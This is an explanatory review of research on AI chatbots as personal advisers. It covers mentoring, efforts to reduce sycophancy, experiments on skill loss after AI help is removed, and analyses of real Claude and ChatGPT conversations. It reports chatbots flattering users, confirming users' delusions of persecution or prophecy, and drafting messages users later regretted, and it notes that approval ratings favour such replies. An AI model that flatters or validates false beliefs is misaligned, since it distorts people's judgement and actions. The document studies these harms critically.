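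Personalizing the chatbot made little difference to most outcomes. Each day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent. Those with a personalized chatbot felt no closer to it than the others, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI in a test about new uses for a household object. After the first conversation, they were less willing than the others to take the chatbot's advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous.

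After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. People whose chatbot had a memory or knew nothing about them had become less comfortable asking other humans, but those whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire had not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why a chatbot that knew nothing about its users had the same effect as one that remembered them.

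Every group used AI, so the fall in comfort may have had a cause other than AI. Five days of thinking about strained relationships and personal boundaries might by itself make people a little warier of others. Adding a group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have been an easy way to check.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. Giving the chatbot a memory did not affect users' social or emotional health, but users were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

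### Moral advice

Experiments on moral advice mostly use invented dilemmas. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT gave conflicting answers when they asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. They showed each of 767 Americans one of its answers, then asked whether it was right to sacrifice one person to stop a runaway trolley from killing five. People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read, even if they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgement without it.

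Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher. Like the Reddit comparison, this study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, not whether anyone would be better off for taking it.

People pay some attention to the reasons an AI gives for its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Ethan Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its advice, and Akbulut and colleagues report that people seldom adopted advice with a bad justification. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means that people don't simply replace their own judgement with the machine's, as full preemption would require. But paying attention to reasons protects people only when bad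 reasons sound bad. Language models are good at producing plausible reasons for almost any conclusion, and in the quiz experiments of the previous section, well-argued false answers persuaded many people.

The trolley problem is also an odd test of deference, since few participants had thought about one before or would have to live with the result. The live chats in Cheng and colleagues' study come closer to real moral advice. Participants had hurt somebody or been hurt, and what the chatbot said changed how willing they were to apologize.

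### What a mentor does

These trials measured comfort, loneliness and the feeling of being understood, but most people want more than this from an older colleague or a favourite teacher. In a 1985 book, the management scholar Kathy Kram divided what mentors do at work into two groups. One includes friendship, counselling, acceptance and setting an example. The other concerns careers, and includes coaching people, giving them difficult assignments, protecting them when something goes wrong, and recommending them to influential people.

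A chatbot can offer acceptance and a fair amount of coaching. It can also challenge people, as one did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, but it knows only what they type. A head chef who has watched a trainee for six months may notice that she blames the suppliers whenever a dish goes wrong, which she would never think to tell a chatbot. The trainee can also see how the chef behaves when a customer sends back the fish at the end of a double shift, and decide whether she wants to be like that.

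Asking people for advice can also lead to introductions. In 2022 researchers published experiments in which they varied the new contacts that LinkedIn suggested to some 20 million users. Fairly distant acquaintances helped people into new jobs more than close contacts did. When the trainee asks the chef how to get into pastry, the chef learns that she is interested and may mention her when a friend's restaurant has an opening. If she asks a chatbot instead, she may get a better answer, but the chef won't learn of her interest.

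No trial here measured any of this, and counting the hours people spend with others would not detect it, because two colleagues can eat lunch together every day without one mentioning that she is thinking of leaving. The result could take years to show, as people miss jobs they never heard about. Cheng has a related worry about disagreement. "AI makes it really easy to avoid friction with other people," she told Stanford University (2026), and she thinks some friction is good for relationships.

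Many people have no mentor for a chatbot to replace, and it might even help them write to someone who could become one. A useful trial would follow new employees for a year or two, some with an AI adviser and some without, and record whom they asked for help and who recommended them for jobs.

### Making chatbots less agreeable

Approval scores are a cause of flattery, so developers can try to reduce it by changing the scores. In 2026 Itai Shapira and colleagues at Harvard proposed a correction that subtracts the unearned bonus for agreement. In the example of the cousin's wedding, this would take 0.2 off the score of the agreeable reply, and the model would go back to agreeing half the time. The hard part is deciding when agreement is unearned, because the man may have had good reason to stay at home.

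Developers can also train a model on examples in which it politely disagrees with a user's false statements. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this reduced sycophancy without harming performance on other tests. But a 2026 paper in *Nature*, by three of the researchers behind the three-week trial, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

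Some simple techniques also reduce flattery. The Stanford team found that a model becomes more critical when it has to begin its reply with "wait a minute". *Ask don't tell*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, found that models flatter less when a user's statement is rephrased as a question. People can do this themselves by typing "Was I wrong to miss the wedding?" instead of "I was right to miss the wedding".

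Companies report progress in reducing flattery. Anthropic, for example, said that its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. Most of the experiments in this section used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so they may overstate how much current chatbots flatter people. They are more useful as evidence of how flattery affects people.

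A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. A chatbot that told everyone they were in the wrong would get a perfect score on the Reddit posts used by Cheng and colleagues, because every writer in that set was in the wrong. A fair test should also include people who behaved well, and give credit only to a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart.

There is also a commercial obstacle to making chatbots less flattering. In Kumar and colleagues' study, raters found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o but preferred GPT-4o on every other measure. After GPT-5 came out, many users asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Judging by the 54.6% who picked the flattering chatbot, offering people a choice of styles won't solve this. In real conversations, users also sometimes press a chatbot to take their side. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that most of the solution will have to come from changing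 the models themselves.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover. One of the document's five central values is human agency, which Newsroom America summarizes in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

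*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that he could regret it and help him think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. This rules out flattery without letting the model decide for him, and it fits the view that an adviser can supply reasons and leave the decision to the person.

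The document also tells the model not to adopt a point of view merely because the user seems to want to hear it. Users can still ask for a particular view, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults users can change. Some people will therefore ask for flattery and get it. This seems less worrying than what happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because someone who asks for flattery is less likely to mistake it for a fair opinion.

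OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the document. An earlier version already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update in April 2025. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models that behave badly, which may do more to prevent sycophancy than the new wording.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since waiting until morning does no harm. It is harder to say what a chatbot should do for a woman who has told it every evening for three months that her husband belittles her, and who wants only sympathy. If it keeps asking how he sees things, it may teach her to doubt herself, as her husband does. Agreeing with her every night may help end the marriage when the chatbot has heard only her side,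 or make the evenings bearable enough that she never confides in her sister.

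## Tests of how well people think once AI help is taken away

An essay written with a chatbot's help doesn't show how well the person writes alone. To find out how using AI affects people's own abilities, researchers let some people do a task with AI, then test them without it and compare their results with those of people who never had AI. If people were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups should have been about equally able at the start, so a clear gap on the test is probably an effect of using AI.

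A low score on such a test can mean that someone never learned a skill, like a pupil who copied the answers to problems on a new topic, or that they lost one they already had, as may happen to an experienced doctor who relies on software. Most experiments so far have studied people like the pupil, while the fear about habits of judgment is mostly about people like the doctor. A test given five minutes after the AI is taken away also measures temporary effects, such as irritation at losing it, so evidence of a lasting habit has to come from tests given days or months later.

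### School mathematics in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known trial of this kind, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

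The researchers varied only the practice. Some classes had their notes and textbooks. Others also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group of classes had a tutoring version, which held the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and had instructions to give hints without giving away the answer. These are the average marks out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades:

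| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%, or about five marks out of 100. Given the margin of error, the true loss could be anything from one mark to ten. The tutoring version more than doubled practice marks but made no detectable difference to exam marks.

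Pupils' most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the lower exam marks. If the chatbot tended to get a practice problem wrong, pupils did little or no worse on the matching exam problem than on the others. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were using it as a crutch. If so, today's far more accurate models wouldn't solve the problem and might make copying more tempting.

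Pupils who used the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, and those who used the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't.

Pupils took each exam straight after the practice, so the trial shows that they learned less from an hour's work, but not that a term with a chatbot made them worse at mathematics than before.

### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also stop trying. They recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some participants had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had the solution to every problem. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which participants could skip without penalty.

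In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and someone bad at fractions could meet that minimum with the AI's help. So the AI group probably kept more weak participants.

The second experiment fixed this by testing participants before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could have been chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%. Skipping was again more common in the AI group, at 8% against 1%.

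The effect on performance therefore looks real but modest, and the effect on persistence is less certain. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. That is plausible, but participants received a flat fee of about three dollars, with no extra pay for right answers. People who skipped fraction problems under those conditions may still work hard on tasks that matter more to them, such as their tax returns. The researchers also don't know whether the effect lasted as long as an hour.

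### Programmers and essay writers

In a trial, Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write two features with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant and the rest coded by hand. The assistant saved about two minutes, which could have been chance. About half an hour later, they took a quiz on Trio. Those who had the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who coded by hand, and the gap was widest on finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), who report the trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, point out that people need such skills to supervise AI.

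This may be because people coding by hand ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong. As in the study in Turkey, though, the quiz tested what people had just learned and came straight afterwards.

The study that attracted most attention is even smaller in the part relevant here. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, there were 55 participants. Of those who used ChatGPT, 83% couldn't quote anything from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% of the others. With about 18 people in each group, that is roughly 15 ChatGPT users compared with an average of two people in each of the other groups, a difference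 too large to attribute to chance.

People who can't remember an essay they wrote may still be able to write another. The brain recordings showed weaker coordination between regions in the ChatGPT group, which news reports took as a sign of damage. But skilled people sometimes show less brain activity than beginners at the same task, so a weaker signal does not by itself indicate harm.

Only a later session, in which people swapped conditions, tested how people wrote once ChatGPT was taken away. Eighteen people took part, and about nine of them had moved from ChatGPT to writing alone. One or two unusual people can shift the average of a group that small, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. The comparison group had also written three essays unaided by then, so they had more practice.

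### Experienced doctors

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a Polish study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed when it was off.

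*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study that compared procedures done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced specialists, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. If AI caused the whole drop, about one in 17 of the later patients had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier.

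It is hard to say whether AI caused the drop, because no group of doctors went without AI over the same period. The later patients may have been healthier, or the season may have mattered. The drop persisted after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

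Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may not have forgotten how to recognize an adenoma. They were still using the software with other patients, and someone used to seeing a box appear around each growth may scan the screen less actively without it. Their active scanning might return within a week of switching the software off for good. Detection rates alone can't show whether the doctors lost skill or fell into a different habit of attention.

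### Why a survey can't settle it

Newspapers often cite a 2025 survey of 666 people by Michael Gerlich alongside these studies. It found that people who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking and to offload more of their thinking. Liu and colleagues class this evidence as correlational, meaning that Gerlich measured AI use and critical thinking but did not change one to test its effect on the other.

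Daily chatbot users can score lower on tests of critical thinking even if AI has no effect on their scores. Imagine 100 people who enjoy working things out and average 80 on such a test, and 100 who don't and average 60. Suppose 20 of the first group and 60 of the second use a chatbot every day, and that this changes nobody's score. The daily users will average 65 and everyone else about 73. A survey would show a gap of about eight points, and a reader might well attribute it to the chatbot.

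Age, schooling and a tiring job could also produce a gap. Statistical adjustment helps only with factors the survey measured well. Offloading is correlated with both AI use and low scores, but this doesn't solve the problem, because people who dislike hard thinking would offload more whether or not AI had made them that way. Trials are still needed, and Gerlich's survey is a good reason to run them.

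### Trials in which people learned more

In some withdrawal tests, people who had access to AI beforehand do better than those who didn't. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in Vermont, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half of the sessions allowed AI. On a test taken straight afterwards without AI, students from those sessions got 63% right, compared with 56% for the rest. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still about five points ahead.

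Like the Turkish pupils who did worse, these students had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards. They mostly asked it to explain things, and spent less of their time writing and more reading. They also attended a selective college, knew that a test was coming, and could win money for right answers.

By the end of June 2026, Walker and colleagues had 1,686 papers on AI relevant to schools in their repository, but they identified only 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the others did not try to establish it. Of the 868 newest papers, only 201 were randomized trials or close to it, and 32 of those were good enough to include.

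They cautiously conclude that AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, but neither use has consistent effects. Most of the new studies took place outside schools, usually with university students, and none shows whether gains last long.

Other summaries are more positive. Of the 75 studies Deming (2026) counted in *The education of an AI skeptic*, 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or null, and 10 were negative. Deming became more optimistic as a result. Contractor and Reyes pooled estimates from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

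These totals mix very different products, and many of the successes come from tools built for teaching. In Sierra Leone, for example, Google's Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations over eight weeks, but teachers set the objectives and pupils worked in pairs. Averages in this field have also often been unreliable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in such syntheses. Springer Nature retracted one that had pooled 51 studies and claimed large benefits, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

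Evidence from ordinary, unsupervised use is less encouraging. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work is among the 52, analysed 3.2 million records from an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, older students began spending less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, their odds of answering the pasteable problems correctly fell by about a quarter relative to the graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70% of the pasteable problems right would get about 64%.

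An AI tutor can also do harm by crowding out other work. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with the tutor participated much less in the rest of the online course, which the researchers suspect is why their grades were lower.

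### Answers, hints and explanations

Two of the experiments recorded how people used the AI, and the pattern is similar in both. The table shows these participants' scores after the AI was taken away.

| Use of AI | Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | Programming quiz (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly to get answers, code or fixes | 65% | 24–39% |
| For hints, explanations or concepts | 76% | 65–86% |
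| No access to AI | 77% | 67% |

These results don't establish that asking for explanations protects people, because the participants chose how to use the AI, and someone who asks why a piece of code works may be a keener learner to begin with. In the fractions experiment, people who had access to the assistant but ignored it did best, at 89%, a result the assistant is unlikely to have caused. The groups of programmers were also very small, and the 86% comes from just two people.

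The table suggests that asking for explanations mostly brought people to the same level as those who had no AI. Apart from those two programmers, nobody who used AI did clearly better than the people without it.

The trial in Turkey is better evidence, because the researchers decided which chatbot each class got. But the tutoring version both withheld answers and had the teachers' notes, which meant it rarely made mistakes. We can't tell from the trial which of these differences helped.

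Withholding answers doesn't always help students learn. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American students practised with feedback from GPT-5. Some immediately got the answer and an explanation, while others had to get through encouragement and hints first. The second group felt more independent and worked harder, but scored lower afterwards.

Other kinds of friction, meaning anything that delays people in getting an answer, have a mixed record too. German students who had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot learned less than those who could use it from the start. In Spain, students did better on a reading test when an algorithm rationed their chatbot access than when they had unlimited access, but no better than students without a chatbot. Deming sensibly advises people to do their own thinking first and then use AI as a tutor or critic. But when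 Singh and colleagues made graduate students attempt a task before seeing the AI's suggestions, the students learned no more than those who got help on demand.

The results are easier to reconcile if learning depends on who does the part of the task that the person is trying to learn. A student who wants to understand gene editing loses little by letting a chatbot find and explain the facts, because she still has to put them together for the test. But a pupil practising algebra gets no practice if the chatbot does the algebra. For the same reason, a hint can be useless if the pupil is stuck on something only a worked example would clear up.

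Barcaui had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation. Those with ChatGPT took 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others. In a surprise test 45 days later, one of the longest delays in this research, the ChatGPT group understood the subject less well. This may simply be because they had spent 2.6 fewer hours on it.

### Calculators and search engines

Parents once had a similar worry about calculators, and researchers studied it the same way, by testing pupils without them. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators in lessons generally did at least as well as other pupils on pencil-and-paper tests. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine), where heavy calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

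The comparison is partly reassuring because it shows that a tool can take over part of a task for years without ruining people's ability to do it, at least when lessons still teach the skill. The fourth-grade result fits the newer trials, since nine-year-olds are still learning the arithmetic that a calculator does for them.

A calculator takes over only one step of a task, as Yang and colleagues point out, while a chatbot can do the other steps too. Liu and colleagues add that chatbots solve almost any problem and rarely refuse. A pupil can use a chatbot like a calculator, by setting up the problem herself and asking it to do only the arithmetic, but nothing about the product encourages her to.

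Search engines are a closer comparison to chatbots, because people use both for the same questions. Stadler and colleagues gave 91 German students 20 minutes to research a scientific topic and write recommendations. Students who used ChatGPT found the task less taxing than those who used Google, but their reasoning was weaker. In the MIT study, people who had used a search engine remembered their essays about as well as people who had written without any tool.

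Both results suggest that choosing web pages and combining information from them makes people think in a way that reading one finished answer doesn't. But neither study tested lasting ability. The German students wrote their recommendations in the same session, and forgetting an essay is a small loss. Search engines also now put AI summaries above their links, so the difference between using a search engine and asking an AI is shrinking.

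### What a test of everyday judgment would look like

Nearly all of these experiments test schoolwork or professional tasks that can be scored, such as working with fractions, writing essays, coding and detecting growths in the bowel. None of them shows whether a person who has asked a chatbot about her family, money and job every day for a year has become worse at thinking about them. The schoolwork results suggest this is possible, but they cannot show how likely it is, because adults have had decades of practice at thinking about their families, unlike pupils who are just starting to learn algebra.

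A proper test would need people who don't yet use an AI adviser, or who would give theirs up for pay. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to use one for personal decisions for six months, and the rest to go without. Everyone would then spend a month without AI before the test, so that any irritation at losing it could fade. The researchers would need roughly 400 people per group at the end to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the three-week flattery trial. They would need about 1,600 per group to detect a difference of 0.1.

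These tests would be hard to mark because nobody can say whether a stranger should take a particular job. Researchers could plant flaws in the material instead. For example, a job offer might promise a bonus on one page and make it discretionary on another, or a friend's account of a quarrel might leave out why her sister was angry. Participants could make any choice they liked, and the researchers would record how many flaws each participant spotted, what they asked before deciding, whether they could give the best reason against their own choice, and whether they wanted to talk to somebody first. Repeating the test six months later would show whether any loss of judgment lasted.

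A third group could use a chatbot that asks for the person's view before giving its own. This would also test a remedy, and separate the effect of having an adviser from the effect of getting verdicts from it.

People who know they are being tested look harder for mistakes than they do in everyday life, so the researchers might hide one flaw in the trial's own paperwork, such as a payment form that is £20 short, and see who notices.

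## What records of real conversations show

People in a trial know that researchers are watching. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend is lying to her is probably not thinking about researchers, but the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a record of what she typed. These records have no control group, so they can't show how she would have managed without the chatbot. But they cover a huge number of people asking their own questions.

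### How researchers study private chats

Companies have language models read users' conversations with AI because no team could read a million of them, and most users would not want a person reading theirs. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the company's tool, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a fixed list of questions about it, such as what the user is working on. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, Claude answers in a sentence, the tool groups similar sentences into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. Researchers see the counts and descriptions but never the conversations, and the tool drops clusters drawn from too few people.

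Other companies do something similar. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Microsoft had GPT-4o sort 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant by type of work, and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini to sort ChatGPT conversations the same way.

Researchers outside the companies need people to hand over their conversations. The largest public collection, WildChat, came from free chatbots that the Allen Institute for AI put on a website for machine learning developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) explains that users had to consent twice to publication. These users were probably more technical than most. Other researchers ask people to donate their chats. For *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), researchers started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after removing role-play and very short chats. Donors chose what to share, so they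 could leave out anything embarrassing.

### How common personal advice is

Personal advice looks either very common or quite rare in OpenAI's figures, depending on the category. *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI and the economist David Deming analysed 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that 28.3% of requests were for practical guidance, but this includes tutoring, how-to questions and brainstorming. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That is still more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day.

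Those figures describe use up to the middle of 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026, but one of its main divisions, into asking, doing and expressing, puts a question about leaving a husband in the same category as a question about boiling an egg.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a classifier to search about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 for people asking what they should do in their own lives. It found about 38,000 such conversations, or 6%. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about money.

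The Claude and ChatGPT figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Claude's users ask for personal advice three times as often. Relationship questions were 12% of the 6%, or about 0.7% of all Claude conversations. OpenAI also counted messages rather than conversations, and someone in distress may send fifty messages in one conversation.

Another classifier labeled Claude sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. By these figures, relationships accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Claude was about twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back, which they did most often about relationships. In a stress test using earlier conversations that had gone wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

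Twenty-two percent of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, for example from friends, family or professionals. This is the most relevant figure for whether Claude replaces other support, but the other 78% may have asked nobody or may not have mentioned it. Some people told Claude that they couldn't get or afford a professional, so Claude hadn't replaced one for them.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

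*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm to people's judgement in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

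Anthropic illustrates three kinds of distortion with the example of a man deciding whether to quit his job. In *reality distortion*, Claude gives him false ideas about how well he would suit other roles. In *value judgement distortion*, he starts to value pay and titles over the creative work he really cares about. In *action distortion*, he sends a cover letter Claude wrote that misrepresents his motives.

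The researchers also recorded four *amplifying factors*, which might make harm more likely but aren't harmful in themselves. These were vulnerability (such as being in a mental health crisis), emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it in daily life, and *authority projection*, which means treating it as a superior, as some users did by calling Claude "Master".

A transcript seldom shows whether harm followed, so the main figures measure the *potential* for disempowerment. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel, and Claude tells her that her partner is a narcissist and drafts a message ending the relationship. The conversation has this potential because it could distort her beliefs and actions, even if she deletes the draft. The disempowerment becomes *actual* if she believes something false about him as a result, or sends a message that doesn't reflect what she wants. The researchers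 could detect this only if she returned to the same conversation and wrote, for example, that she regretted sending it.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the issue rarely arises, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each distortion and factor. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe. The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's summary.

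| Distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe vulnerability appeared in about one conversation in 300. As each amplifying factor became more severe, the potential for disempowerment generally rose too.

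The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%. The share was about 5% for health and below 1% for software.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual distortion only in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. They found signs in about a tenth of those with potential for reality distortion and 2% of those with potential for action distortion. They regard these figures as a lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. They found no signs of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence of safety, since people rarely say that a chatbot has changed their values.

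### From a small rate to 76,000 conversations a day

To show what a rate of 0.076% could mean, Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day:

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

The multiplication applies Claude's rate to a much larger service. About 40% of the Claude conversations involved software development, while programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. A chatbot that people used more for personal matters might have a higher rate, and a less agreeable one might have a lower rate. The 76,000 are also conversations, not people, so someone who discusses the same conspiracy every night would count seven times a week.

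Rare events are also hard to count with an imperfect classifier. The researchers report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test, because on a four-level scale a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level except on severe cases. Suppose 30 conversations in 100,000 are truly severe, and the classifier catches 27 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest. It would flag 77 in total, almost exactly the published rate, but only about a third of those would be truly severe. The true rate could also be higher than the published one, since the first filter wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise estimates.

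### What people asked for

When Claude distorted reality, it usually agreed with what the user already believed rather than making something up. Some users thought that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and others thought they were prophets. Claude confirmed these ideas emphatically, the users built on them, and the conversations tended to escalate.

Conversations in which people asked for moral verdicts or instructions were more likely to stay at the same level. Some people had Claude write every message to a love interest, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. These people asked Claude what to do and usually accepted the answer. Anthropic points out that Claude wasn't pushing them towards anything. Reducing sycophancy would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

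Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. The paper includes phrases such as "it wasn't me", but these come from a language model's summaries and are illustrative, not verbatim.

About 3,850 conversations showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude. Most of these users still had some human support, but in about a quarter of cases it had collapsed, meaning it was absent or the user had rejected it. The transcripts can't show whether these people turned to Claude because they had lost touch with others, or the other way round.

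### Approval and the rise over time

Users can give a conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also shares it with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 of these rated conversations. For all three distortions, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred a flattering chatbot.

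Ratings were below average when there were signs, often including regret, that Claude had actually distorted someone's values or actions. But they stayed above average when people had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

Training on such ratings could make the problem worse. To test one of Anthropic's reward models, the researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. They then took a new set of replies to each conversation and picked the ones the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies didn't change much, so the reward model didn't offer much protection, though it was less of a problem than raw thumbs-up ratings might be.

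Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People were also discussing more personal subjects, though the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations.

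The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3%, even though the number of disempowering conversations is still 30. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right.

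### Asking a model for verdicts

Most people who ask a chatbot for personal advice are not in crisis, but a gradual change in how they ask could still matter. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat a model as an authority on subjective personal questions. Cheng and Ibrahim also led the flattery experiments and the three-week trial described earlier. The paper defines four pairs of roles that a user can give a model. The examples here are invented.

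| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | *Interpreter*: "Is she angry with me?" | *Contextualizer*: "What might her message mean?" |
| Judging right and wrong | *Evaluator*: "Was I rude to him?" | *Deliberator*: "How might he see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | *Decision-maker*: "Should I take the job?" | *Strategist*: "What are my options?" |
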